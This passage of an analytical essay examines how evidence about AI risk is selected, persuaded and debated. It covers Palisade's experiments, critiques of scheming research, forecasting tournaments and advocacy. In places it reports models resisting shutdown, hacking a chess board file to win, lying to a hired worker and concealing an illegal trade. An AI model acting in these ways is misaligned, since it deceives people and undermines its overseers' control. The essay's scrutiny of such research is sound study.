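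The newer method also involves selecting evidence. The staff member explains the whole case for AI risk to people, notes which steps they doubt, and looks for a current AI system that illustrates each of those steps. This is a sensible way to find out what an audience needs to hear about, but the staff member is looking for supporting examples, and a listener who sees only the successes can't tell how many attempts failed. The shutdown experiments began with a request for demonstrations that AI systems with almost any goal would seek power or resist being switched off. The staff member later said that the result doesn't really show this, and that Palisade published it because it was surprising. An organisation that cared only about frightening people would have little reason to admit that.

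The staff member also said that most of this research wouldn't change Palisade's own view. If its researchers found in 2026 that models can't yet copy themselves effectively, they would still expect later models to manage it. Part of this asymmetry is reasonable, even though it sounds as if no evidence could change their conclusion. One success refutes the claim that AI can never do something, while one failure is only weak evidence against the claim that it will some day. But if Palisade already expects self-replication within a few years, a success in 2026 is mainly evidence about timing. It shouldn't make an audience that shares this expectation much more worried about the eventual outcome.

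Palisade also defended its work by comparing it to research on smoking. Scientists who suspected that cigarettes cause cancer wanted to show it, and an observer could have guessed what they would find, but they could still do good research by reporting negative results and not overstating positive ones. Palisade added that it publishes its transcripts and code, that it doesn't consider current models dangerous in the way it worries about, and that some results were surprising. The researcher had expected some models to rewrite the board file but couldn't predict which, and hadn't expected them to try replacing their opponent or running their own copy of Stockfish to get moves.

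The comparison is right that wanting a result doesn't spoil the research. But a study comparing smokers with non-smokers can find no difference, while researchers looking for one example of bad behaviour stop only when they find it or give up. Published transcripts let outsiders check that the behaviour happened, much as they might check that the advocate's slide is genuine. Outsiders still can't see how many other set-ups the researchers tried first, unless those are published too. The surprises are modest evidence that the researchers didn't simply build the behaviour into the experiment.

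Palisade also tests its explanations on people. In 2025 it held about 65 sessions with small groups of paid participants, mostly college students who came to its office and people recruited online through survey sites. The staff explained the AI situation as they saw it, noted what confused or surprised people, and revised the material for the next group. By the later sessions, they had settled on the exact sentences for much of the presentation. Participants could interrupt, but only about three sessions were organized around their own questions. When an outsider suggested that Palisade mostly gave people information and let them decide what was useful, a staff member corrected this and said the aim was to produce videos and similar material that would address common misconceptions.

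One demonstration from this work gives participants a simple cipher to solve, then shows them DeepSeek's r1 model trying out ideas and solving it, usually faster than they did. An earlier version used graduate-level mathematics and didn't work because nobody could follow it. People who see the cipher version tend to stop objecting that AI can't be creative, though the staff member thinks many would still say it can't if asked.

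Revising a talk in this way makes it clearer, but may also make it more persuasive for reasons unrelated to its truth. If the staff keep whatever wording ends an objection, they will keep both sentences that answer it and sentences that only make it awkward to raise. They could tell these apart by asking participants afterwards to explain both the argument and the best reply to it. A harder test would be to spend as many sessions revising a talk for the opposite conclusion. If that talk persuaded people just as well, neither talk's success would be evidence for its conclusion.

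There is also some evidence that Palisade wants to hear objections. In September 2024, *Bounty for Evidence on Some of Palisade Research's Beliefs* (benwr and Ladish, 2024) offered money for evidence bearing on the organisation's beliefs. One reader replied with an argument against Palisade's claim that humans and powerful misaligned AI would end up in a life-or-death conflict over resources. Paying for evidence is one way to narrow the motivation gap, since it gives doubters a reason to write.

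By the time a result reaches legislators, other people have usually selected from it again. Palisade Research quotes Congressman Scott Perry, who told a House hearing that AI had "chosen on occasion to further its goals" over its programmers' goals. He kept the "on occasion", but listeners couldn't have learned from it that o3 resisted shutdown in 7 percent of runs under one instruction and 79 percent under another. That difference suggests that much of the behaviour came from unclear instructions, though it leaves the 7 percent unexplained.

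### What the ape researchers left out

In the 1960s and 1970s, several researchers thought they had taught apes to use language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan, and a gorilla called Koko learned over a thousand signs. The psychologist Herbert Terrace hoped for similar results from a chimpanzee he named Nim Chimpsky, but he recorded every session and counted the signs. He found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting Nim, who seemed to sign more or less at random until he got what he wanted. Funding for the field collapsed after Terrace published his results.

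Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lessons from a Chimp* that research on AI scheming is repeating these mistakes. An AI system schemes when it covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers didn't intend. The researchers work at the UK's AI Security Institute, and they say they want better methods because they take the risk seriously.

One of their complaints is that famous examples are often anecdotes that lose important details as people repeat them. According to a widely quoted story, GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit to get past a test meant to keep out bots, and lied to him about being blind. But a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and had browsed the web for the model. The transcript isn't public, so outsiders can't tell how much more help the model got.

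Summerfield and colleagues also object that many studies lack a proper control condition. In one, researchers told models to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous information and found that they did, which shows little more than that models follow instructions. In others, a model faces two conflicting goals, such as finishing a set of problems and letting itself be shut down. They suggest also testing the model on a harmless conflict of the same kind, for example by telling it to recommend one dessert and then saying that another is better. If the model wavers as often over desserts as over shutdown, its wavering over shutdown is no special evidence that it wants to survive.

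A control like this measures how often a harmless model produces an alarming result, which the listener in the ten-test example needed to know. If harmless and dangerous models behave badly equally often in an experiment, the result should not change how likely she thinks it is that the model is dangerous, however alarming the transcript is.

In their review of the chess experiment, Summerfield and colleagues accept that o3 often tried to cheat, since it attempted to rewrite the board in 74 percent of games, compared with 8 percent for DeepSeek R1. But the experimenters also counted some unexpected moves as hacking because the model might have been trying to confuse its opponent. Summerfield and colleagues point out that these could simply have been bad moves.

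They also worry about group loyalty. They write that most of the scheming papers came from a small set of overlapping authors in a close community that expects human-level AI soon, and that such people may be prone to over-interpret what they see. Ten papers from this community are therefore weaker evidence than ten independent ones, because the same assumptions may have shaped them all.

Their own case also rests largely on selected examples. They say that not every criticism applies to every paper and that the field has good standards for sharing data and code, but they don't count how many studies have each fault. They do say that, as far as they could see, none of the main scheming papers they cite had been formally peer reviewed.

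One researcher who had worked on some of the criticised studies, and had helped to start this line of research, welcomed the critique and agreed that future work should be more rigorous. The researcher also pointed out that Summerfield and colleagues were calling the research preliminary rather than bad. Some of the original papers had included similar caveats. For example, a study in which a model made an illegal trade and then hid it from its manager was presented as an existence proof, with no conclusions about how likely such behaviour was in practice. Summerfield and colleagues praise caveats of this kind, but note that other people cite the results without them.

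How much selection matters depends on which claim a study supports. One clear example is enough to show that an AI system can deceive its user, even if the researchers tried nine other set-ups first. But those nine set-ups are most of the evidence on whether AI systems tend to deceive their users. Palisade acknowledges in its appeal that existence proofs reveal less than one would like about when and why models misbehave, and says it plans to vary prompts and environments systematically. An audience could learn much more from those experiments, provided that Palisade also publishes the unremarkable results.

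In 2026, AI agents took unauthorised actions on real computer systems, which shows that such behaviour isn't limited to fictional scenarios that researchers write to invite it. The incidents don't show how common the behaviour is, because news reports cover agents that break into another company's system, not the ones that do their jobs. Nor do they show on their own whether the agents were scheming or were pursuing an assigned task by means that nobody had thought to rule out. They are only indirect evidence about whether much more capable systems would cause a catastrophe.

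## What happens when believers and doubters argue about AI risk at length?

People listening to a talk usually can't find out what the speaker left out. In a long argument, each side can question the other, and someone who started with one-sided evidence should hear the rest from her opponents. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how people predict events, has twice had people who disagree about AI risk argue for at least two months. Both times, they disagreed almost as much at the end as at the start.

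### The persuasion tournament

The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Eighty-nine were specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and biological risks. The other eighty were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events up to about two years ahead. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants first made forecasts alone, then joined online groups of their own type, and typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

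The organisers couldn't wait until 2100 to award prizes, so they offered bonuses to people who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts. To earn a bonus, participants had to learn what their opponents thought, but they didn't have to agree with it.

The largest disagreement was about AI. The median AI expert put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants.

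Several participants blamed the format. The organisers spread the discussion over 59 questions, and one superforecaster thought people had mostly run out of things to say after a couple of weeks, though the discussion went on for nearly three months. He would have preferred to focus on a few cruxes, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. Another participant often waited more than a week for a reply and had forgotten their reasoning by the time it came. They knew their teammates only as a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. A third wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn.

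The experts may also have been unusual. About half of them dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters. About 42 percent of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes AI risk seriously, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. The 3 percent figure is therefore a poor guide to what AI experts in general believe.

### The adversarial collaboration

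In *The Extinction Tournament*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had never encountered the arguments about AI extinction before. He doubted that even a smart person could absorb them in a couple of months of discussion that also covered a dozen other questions.

The institute tested this idea in April and May 2023 through an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the project recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of human extinction from AI below 1 percent in the tournament. It also recruited eleven concerned participants, mostly through staff at Open Philanthropy (which funded the project) and the wider effective altruist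 community.

The sceptics read a series of essays arguing that this could be the most important century in history, and most of them attended question sessions with AI risk experts. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side and tried to summarise that person's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

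| Question | Sceptics' median | Concerned group's median |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an AI existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10 percent | 25 percent |
| The same, at the end | 0.12 percent | 20 percent |
| Chance that AI kills more than 60 percent of people within a five-year period before 2100 | 1 percent | 32 percent |
| Chance of AI that outperforms humans in over 95 percent of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90 percent | 88 percent |
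| Chance of extinction or other severe harm from AI in the next thousand years | 30 percent | 40 percent |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Most of the 22 participants changed their estimates, but not by enough to bring the two groups together. Six concerned participants lowered theirs and none raised them, but three of the six gave the political and public response to AI as their reason. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments had begun to talk about regulation, so about half of the change in this group came from the news. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them, not counting one who corrected a typing error.

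These results count against Alexander's explanation. If the sceptics had doubted the risk only because they hadn't heard the case, 80 hours should have raised their estimates further than from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. But the organisers had chosen sceptics who still gave low estimates in the earlier tournament, so the arguments had already failed to persuade them. The study doesn't show how an undecided person would respond to the same 80 hours.

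The sceptics were also more worried than a reader would guess from their probability estimates. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought governments should respond in the same way to a 1 percent chance of AI killing 60 percent of humanity as to a 25 percent chance. An advocate who wants support for safety research may not need to persuade sceptics to raise their estimates.

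### Which explanations survived

Rosenberg and colleagues found moderate evidence that misunderstanding didn't cause the disagreement, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. They then looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change people's estimates. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 candidates.

The researchers scored each crux by how much its answer would move someone on average. For example, suppose a concerned participant puts the risk at 25 percent. She thinks there is a 20 percent chance of some reassuring result, which would lower her estimate to 6.2 percent, while its absence would raise it to 29.7 percent. Her expected estimate is

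0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25 percent.

The estimate a person expects to hold later has to equal her current one, because if she expected it to be higher or lower, she should already have changed her estimate. At least half of the participants in each group had a question that was roughly this informative to them.

The two groups mostly had different cruxes. The concerned participants cared about progress in making AI systems pursue their makers' goals, while the sceptics wanted to know about new lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. One of the best shared cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find a system able to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. So different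 expectations about the next few years explain little of the disagreement.

Expectations about the more distant future explain much more of the disagreement. The groups nearly agreed about the next thousand years, but the concerned group expected most of the trouble before 2100. The groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

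The disagreements on these questions reflected broader differences in outlook. The sceptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived, and expected humans to be in a similar position once AI became much more capable. The concerned group was also more willing to trust arguments with many theoretical steps. Neither starting point is obviously biased, and 80 hours of discussion about AI is unlikely to change how someone weighs theory against precedent.

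Another informative crux for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because people expect their peers to change their minds only if they have learned something important, though a wish to fit in could also explain it. Either way, a group's views can stay the same for a long time if every member is waiting for someone else to change first.

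### Underestimating progress and underestimating danger

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 of the tournament's questions whose answers were known by 2025. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance and experts 8.6 percent. Averaged over four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes a 9.7 percent chance and experts 24.6 percent. The institute concluded from its 2026 surveys and recent benchmark results that the median expert was still underestimating progress.

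The experts deserve some credit for being less wrong about AI, where expecting rapid change helped them. But experts also expected faster change than superforecasters did in green technology, where their forecasts were less accurate. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, the median superforecaster expected $4.50, and it cost $7.50.

Someone can be badly wrong about the speed of AI progress and still be right about extinction. In the adversarial collaboration, both groups already thought that very capable AI would probably exist by 2100, with final medians of 90 percent for the sceptics and 88 percent for the concerned group. Their final medians for an AI catastrophe were 0.12 percent and 20 percent. If a catastrophe requires such a system, these figures imply that the chance of catastrophe once it exists is about 0.13 percent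 for the sceptics and 23 percent for the concerned group. This calculation is rough because the medians come from different questions. Convincing everyone that capable AI is certain to arrive this century would leave nearly all of the gap in place.

It matters when the AI arrives, because an earlier date leaves more years for something to go wrong and less time to prepare. When the organisers asked the tournament's superforecasters to assume human-level or similarly transformative AI by 2070, their median estimate of extinction more than quadrupled, to about 1 percent. By their own reasoning, sceptics who expected slow progress should have become more worried since 2022. But quadrupling 0.12 percent gives about half a percent, far below 20 percent.

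The institute found no reliable relationship between participants' accuracy on short-run questions and their estimates of long-term risk. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and individuals in both groups did no better than a simple rule predicting that nothing would change. Campaigners and doubters therefore can't show whether AI will kill everyone by citing short-run results, such as the mathematics result or a good record on elections.

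### Talking to researchers one at a time

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. Gates presented two arguments, one that highly intelligent systems would fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and another that they would have an incentive to avoid being switched off. Gates then discussed the researchers' reactions with them and emailed most of them five or six months later.

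Gates reports in *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment* that 82 of the 86 people contacted replied, and 51 percent said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs. Fifteen percent said it had led them to do something new at work, though none of them had expressed interest during the interview in working on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.

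The best predictor of a lasting effect was whether the researcher reported a change of mind during the interview, with a correlation of 0.49 among 50 people. Whether they found the arguments valid and how soon they expected human-level AI didn't predict it. Researchers who found the arguments invalid had published less influential work on average. But Gates compared many variables without correcting for multiple comparisons, so some of the weaker patterns are probably due to chance.

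A researcher who came away thinking the case was weaker than she had supposed could also truthfully report a "lasting effect". Others may have said yes to be polite to someone who had spent an hour with them. Without a comparison group, nobody knows how many researchers would have changed their minds in those months anyway.

Gates collected data only on the researchers and didn't record whether any of the 97 conversations changed the interviewer's estimate of the risk, though some researchers presumably raised serious objections. Palisade's sessions also focused on what confused or surprised the audience. The adversarial collaboration was better in this respect because it recorded both sides' estimates before and after.

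Gates learned that people in reinforcement learning and statistical inference tended to be sympathetic, while those in computer vision and optimisation tended to be less interested, and so planned to contact more of the former and probably fewer of the latter. That's a sensible way to recruit people, but it also means hearing fewer objections. If an advocate follows such a plan for years, more and more of the experts she meets will agree with her, and she could easily mistake this for evidence that she is right.

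Surveys have a similar problem. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning the arguments may make people worried, but people who find the arguments silly at first are also less likely to keep reading about them.

### Why listeners resist

A Finnish data scientist wrote in 2022 about trying for years to form an opinion on AI risk and failing. She had a degree in machine learning, built AI systems for a living, and helped run an effective altruism group where many of her friends were worried about AI. At first she avoided the question by telling people that the misuse of AI mattered more, that she didn't know enough, or that she wasn't talented enough to help. Then she noticed that she found other existential risks likely only when she knew nothing about the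 science behind them.

So she read the books her friends recommended. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had inspired several people she later asked, but she found some passages so strange that she took the risk less seriously. She much preferred Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, but it convinced her only that the problem could be studied meaningfully. When she asked friends what they had read before they were convinced, most said they had always known the subject was important and had started reading for that reason.

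She then took a course on AI safety and found herself pretending to fit in. She used the right jargon, talked about what "we" should work on, and felt relieved after each meeting that nobody had noticed. She kept her real doubts out of the discussion, so it couldn't resolve them. Judging the course by what she said in class would have overestimated its success, and the same could be true of some of Gates's interviews.

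She considered whether her doubts were motivated and found motives on both sides. She didn't want humanity to be in danger. But believing that it was would have been convenient, because she had the right skills and many people she admired worked on the problem. If the worry was mistaken, the movement she loved had made an enormous error, and she might have to leave it. She thought she would be happier if she could press a button and become convinced. A friend who assumed she was resisting an unwelcome truth would have been wrong about which belief she preferred, at least by her own account.

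She also felt that the people trying to convince her rarely treated her concerns as information and were only judging whether she was worth the effort, though she added that this was probably unfair to most of them. The course's designer replied that she was probably unconvinced largely because she held arguments to an unusually high standard. He also rewrote a passage she had criticised for describing an AI system as deceiving people when it had only learned behaviour that misled them. This is one of the few recorded cases of a persuader changing anything in response to a listener, though he changed his wording and not his estimate of the risk.

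Some people have a good reason not to engage even this much. A commenter on Seth Herd's essay about bias and AI risk argued that if a stranger tells you to give half your money to charity, you may correctly infer that he doesn't have your best interests at heart, however clever his reasoning. The commenter wasn't surprised that such arguments fail and didn't think they should succeed.

Someone who can't easily tell a good argument from a skilful bad one can reasonably change her mind only slightly when she hears an argument she can't answer. Suppose she gives a claim a 5 percent chance of being true, then hears a case for it in which she can't find a flaw. If she would fail to find one 90 percent of the time when such a claim was true and 72 percent of the time when it was false, finding no flaw multiplies the odds by only 1.25, and she should raise her estimate to about 6 percent. An advocate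 who sees that she has no answer but has hardly changed her mind may think she is being stubborn.

The policy also leads her to dismiss true warnings, so she needs another way to learn about them. She could ask someone she trusts who knows the subject, or wait for evidence that doesn't depend on the speaker's skill. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration did something similar. They gave little weight to long theoretical arguments, but said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities, or a change of mind among their peers, would shift their views.

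### What a lasting disagreement says about bias

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), who ran the tournament, write in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that bias might explain the lack of movement in participants' forecasts. The result would be puzzling if participants were methodically weighing evidence, but less so if they were looking for confirmation of what they already believed, which is safer when nobody can soon show that a forecast was wrong. The researchers point out that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

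Both findings fit the explanation, but they also fit others. Someone who thinks the danger will come from systems far more capable than today's will make ordinary forecasts for the next few years and alarming ones for later. Overestimating how much other people worry is a mistake, but it could come from spending time with people who share one's own worry. One superforecaster who expected AI to be important admitted that, after so long on LessWrong, he had mostly forgotten that smart people thought recent advances were hype. Forgetting this made him worse at arguing with them, but it doesn't show that he wanted AI to be dangerous.

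*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* explains a theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann, which shows that rational people with the same prior probabilities cannot disagree once their current estimates and their rationality are common knowledge between them. Any lasting disagreement therefore seems suspicious, because the participants must have failed to meet at least one of these conditions. But they may simply have started with different priors, which can happen without any motive or mistake in reasoning.

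Suppose Nadia puts the chance of catastrophe at 25 percent and Tom puts it at 0.1 percent, and both read a report that they agree should double the odds. Nadia goes to 40 percent and Tom to 0.2 percent. Both have updated correctly, but the gap between them has grown from about 25 percentage points to about 40. Tom would need evidence that multiplied his original odds by 333 to reach Nadia's starting estimate.

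The groups in the adversarial collaboration could still have asked why a careful person would start somewhere so different, and treated each other's opinions as some evidence. They seem to have done little of this, which is a reason to suspect overconfidence on both sides. But it isn't obvious how far they should have moved, because even meeting in the middle can be calculated in different ways. Averaging their final medians of 20 and 0.12 percent gives about 10 percent, which favours the concerned group, while taking the geometric mean of the odds gives about 1.7 percent, which favours the sceptics.

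Long arguments on other subjects often end this way too. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 percent of scholars who had worked with opponents on scientific disputes reported that beliefs had changed, 24 percent reported no change, and 41 percent gave a more complicated answer, such as that each theory had evolved a bit. Scholars rarely gave up their original theory. The lack of convergence over AI risk is therefore only weak evidence that believers or doubters are unusually biased.

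People with a stake in a belief can change their minds when the evidence addresses their reasons. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes earlier experiments in which an AI system durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by discussing the theories with them and tailoring evidence to what each person believed. Many psychologists had expected such believers to reject the evidence because they wanted the theory to be true. But conspiracy theories usually include claims about past events that people can check, whereas nobody can yet check a prediction about what AI will do in 2080.

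*Why They Disagree* (2025), which analyses arguments about AI on Lex Fridman's podcast, concludes that the two sides differ mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect, and less in their moral values. It also cautions that the reasons people give in public may not be the ones that led them to their opinions. An observer can therefore understand the whole argument without learning whether anyone in it is biased.

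The cruxes from the adversarial collaboration may eventually provide better evidence of motivated reasoning. In 2023, sceptics said they would become more worried if testers found AI systems that could copy themselves and avoid shutdown, and concerned participants said they would become less worried if nobody had found any by 2030. If testers find such systems and the sceptics then come up with a reason to dismiss the finding, it will be fair to suspect them of defending a conclusion. It will be equally fair to suspect the concerned participants if nobody has found any by 2030 and their risk estimates haven't changed.

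## Should the people who study the risk also campaign about it?

Governments will probably decide how to regulate AI before researchers agree on how dangerous it is. In the meantime, people will argue for and against regulation, and those who know most about the risk are obvious candidates to take part. But everyone else relies on their judgment, and arguing for a side can change what the arguer believes, though the shift in the debating experiments was only a few points.

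### Scouts and soldiers

The terms used in this dispute come from Julia Galef's *The Scout Mindset* (2021). Someone in a scout mindset tries to see what is true, even if she won't like it, while someone in a soldier mindset defends a position she already holds. Galef recommends the scout mindset.

Holly Elmore organises protests for PauseAI, a group that wants to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems. In 2024 she complained that many people who shared her worries had turned Galef's advice into a fear of persuasion. She had seen people shake at the thought of being photographed at a protest next to an "unnuanced" sign. She argued that a scout's map is worthless unless soldiers use it, and that a scout whose officer ignores her report should fight to be heard. Elmore said she had designed her campaign as a scout, planned protests as an officer and attended them as a soldier,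 and that doing all three had improved her map. She compared protesters to insecticide-treated bednets, which protect people from malaria but would help nobody if they hesitated over the slight chance of doing harm.

One reader objected that this argues from a metaphor. What an army needs is not evidence about whether persuading people distorts one's judgment. The bednet comparison also has a weakness, because researchers had tested bednets in randomised trials, and nobody has tested a pause. Another reader listed ways a pause could backfire even for someone who cares only about safety. China could pull ahead, companies could rush to catch up once the pause ended, the issue could become partisan, or AI labs could move to countries with weaker rules. This reader thought that other people had studied the question as carefully as Elmore and reached different conclusions, so their reluctance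 to campaign wasn't squeamishness.

Elmore also wrote that some interventions don't need a highly accurate map. That's true of the risk estimate, since a person who would support a pause at a 5 percent risk doesn't need to know whether the real figure is 10 or 40 percent. But she does need to know whether a pause would make things better or worse, a question Elmore called "kind of a no-brainer".

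Elmore's own experience is weak evidence that campaigning doesn't damage judgment, since people rarely notice bias in themselves. She is probably right that one afternoon of protesting won't ruin anyone's mind, given how little the debaters' views shifted. By 2026 she was publicly criticising allies, including Yudkowsky. In *holly elmore exposes ai doom enablers*, an interview with her, Shapira credits her with surfacing uncomfortable truths but says he pushes back when she psychoanalyses the people she criticises. This behaviour doesn't show whether she is seeking the truth or defending a position, since a truth-seeker fighting to be heard might act the same way.

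### What a slogan leaves out

In 2023, the LessWrong member jacobjacob brought Holly Elmore together with Rob Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, for *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy*. Miles had taken a sign saying only "Careful Now" to a protest, because he wasn't sure what else he could fully endorse that would fit on a sign. He said it felt almost dishonest to shout for a policy when he saw at least a 20 percent chance that it would make things worse.

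Elmore replied that a slogan leaves out detail but is still correct. "Pause AI" leaves out how and for how long, but people who hear it mostly learn that AI is dangerous and that there is something they can support. She added that she wasn't very concerned if their picture of AI was biased towards danger, because she had little time and the warning was her priority.

She is right that a vague statement can still be true, but true statements can also leave people with a biased picture. Selecting only the facts that support one side does less harm on a placard, where people expect it, than in a researcher's briefing, where they expect to hear both sides.

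Elmore also mentioned a co-organiser who wasn't sure that a pause was a good idea but was more confident that advocating for one was. His position is consistent, since a campaign for a pause might produce milder rules that he supports. But a passer-by would wrongly count him as another person who had concluded that AI development should stop.

Short messages can still be misunderstood. A protest at Meta's offices told the company not to release its models for anyone to download, and Elmore thought this message was as clear as it could be. Someone on Twitter took it to imply that foreign companies couldn't build models as good as Meta's, and hinted that she was racist.

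Long, careful messages may also be misreported. In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter whose 1,171 signatories include the chief scientist of OpenAI and a co-founder of Anthropic. It says that society "may need the option to buy time", and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, accurately described this as a request for tools to slow AI if needed. A day later, ABC11's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) told readers that staff had urged the government to slow AI down. Some signatories may want that, but the letter they signed asks only for the tools to do it.

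Even if a researcher avoids slogans, a journalist may reduce her statement to one. She could limit the damage by working out beforehand what the shortest version will be and whether she could stand by it.

Miles worried more about what campaigning does to the speaker. He compared careful thinking to making semiconductors in a clean room, and politics to mud wrestling. He said a person might choose a framing because it persuades people, then forget why she chose it and believe the distorted version. He doubted that anyone could reliably switch between the two ways of thinking. Elmore answered that protesting was hard and unpopular with her peers, so she was hardly taking the easy path. That answers people who had told her protest might corrupt her by being too much fun, but someone who hated protesting could still come to believe her own distorted framing.

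### Saying how worried one is

Nate Soares thinks that people who work on AI policy understate their case. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he recalls a dinner at which he urged the other guests to tell an elected official what they really feared. The strongest concern they raised was that future AI systems might help Iran build nuclear material. The official replied with a much bigger worry, that AI might begin to wipe out humanity in as little as three years.

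Soares also describes a disagreement over SB 1047, a California bill that would have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to say explicitly that AI threatened human extinction. They didn't, and the governor vetoed the bill. One of the drafters concluded that it should have been milder, but Soares thought it should have been blunter. He argued that politicians had taken it for an attempt to regulate an ordinary industry, since someone who believed that everyone was about to die wouldn't ask for annual reports. He admits that the veto fits both explanations.

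Soares's main evidence that bluntness works is the response to his book with Yudkowsky. They approached about seven national security professionals for an endorsement, and five gave strong praise. He also discloses that few of the celebrities they emailed replied, and that most elected officials and people working in AI declined to comment. The endorsements show that some influential people welcome a blunt warning, but not that a blunt bill would have passed.

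His advice has another advantage even if it wins no votes, because an official can respond to a speaker's actual reasons only if she gives them. If she expects extinction but talks about terrorists, the official could refute everything she says about terrorists without changing her mind.

But a person can ask for a modest measure without hiding anything. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) says that many safety advocates, including his company, had so far asked for measures such as transparency laws and chip export controls partly because nothing more seemed possible. He also says it was hard to design stronger rules before anyone knew what form AI's effects would take. An advocate who asks for little for the second reason can support a weak bill and still answer truthfully if a legislator asks how frightened she is.

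One reader of Soares's essay warned against acting as if a belief were obvious when the audience doesn't share it, because listeners then feel less free to disagree. Soares replied that he wasn't asking anyone to pretend. Other readers rightly corrected his claim that hardly anybody who has studied the subject thinks the danger is really small. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration spent a median of 80 hours on the subject and ended up estimating the danger at 0.12 percent.

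### What campaigning does to a research community

Richard Ngo, a researcher then at OpenAI, worried less about individual minds than about the culture of the field. In 2023 he sketched two futures for AI safety, which he said he had exaggerated. In one, the field attracts the best young machine learning researchers, who come to play with new models and share ideas, and it has plenty of competent people to write regulation when the public demands it. In the other, it resembles the environmental movement, with a broader reach but fewer experts, and it blocks some of the most useful work on the problem it wants to solve, as environmentalists did when they opposed nuclear power.

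He gave a few examples of the second. Someone had told a friend of his that he was "worse than Hitler". An activist had objected to research on how AI systems work internally, saying companies could use it to make their products look safe.

A reader replied that one could easily swap the happy and unhappy endings. The researchers might make too little progress in time, or attract talented people who speed up the race, while a mass movement might win laws and billions in funding, as the environmental movement has for clean energy. Ngo agreed that climate activists had helped to fund renewables, but thought money would do less for AI safety, where progress is harder to measure. He was asking people to think about how campaigning for a pause would affect the community, not to stop campaigning. Another reader asked him to disclose his employer more prominently, and he did so within an hour.

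Ngo's anecdotes don't establish a trend, but an argument in 2025 gives his worry some support. In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, Tegmark (2025) divided people into those who want to race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) safely and those who don't want to race at all. He was promoting a public statement against racing, and had deliberately left its terms loose so that experts could settle the details once the public supported the principle. One reader suggested a third group, who were deeply uncertain and wanted to fund both safety research and efforts to stop the race. Another called this group "fake", saying that most people who claimed to hold the position were insincere, but he offered no evidence about how many were. In this exchange, uncertainty about an unsolved question, which is normal in a research seminar, became grounds for suspicion.

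Another commenter defended taking sides. This person wrote that the norms that make a forum good at finding the truth aren't always the ones most likely to keep our families alive, and that sometimes one has to optimise for convincing people, or even shame them. That may be correct about politics, but a person who suspends those norms has to rely on what she already believes about how dangerous AI is and which policy would help, and the norms were her best protection against being wrong about both.

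A speech from September 2025 shows what can go wrong. Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor, warned a conference of American national conservatives about extinction, but spent most of the speech on how superintelligence would ruin education, work, marriage and religion. He urged them to treat its developers as "betrayers of our species, traitors to our nation, apostates to our faith". When he posted the text on an effective altruism forum, a reader asked whether he really opposed atheism and genetic engineering, and said it would be manipulative to talk as if he did. Miller answered that he had been an atheist for decades, was now an agnostic, and had no objection to modest genetic selection.

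Miller had also told the conference that the more people know about AI, the more likely they think doom is. A forum reader pointed out that most of the people building AI seem to disagree. Miller conceded that he should have said people who know more about AI *risk and safety*. That is a much weaker claim, because people who find the arguments silly tend to stop reading about them. The forum's norms led to a correction, but few of the people who had heard the speech were likely to see it.

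### Dividing the work

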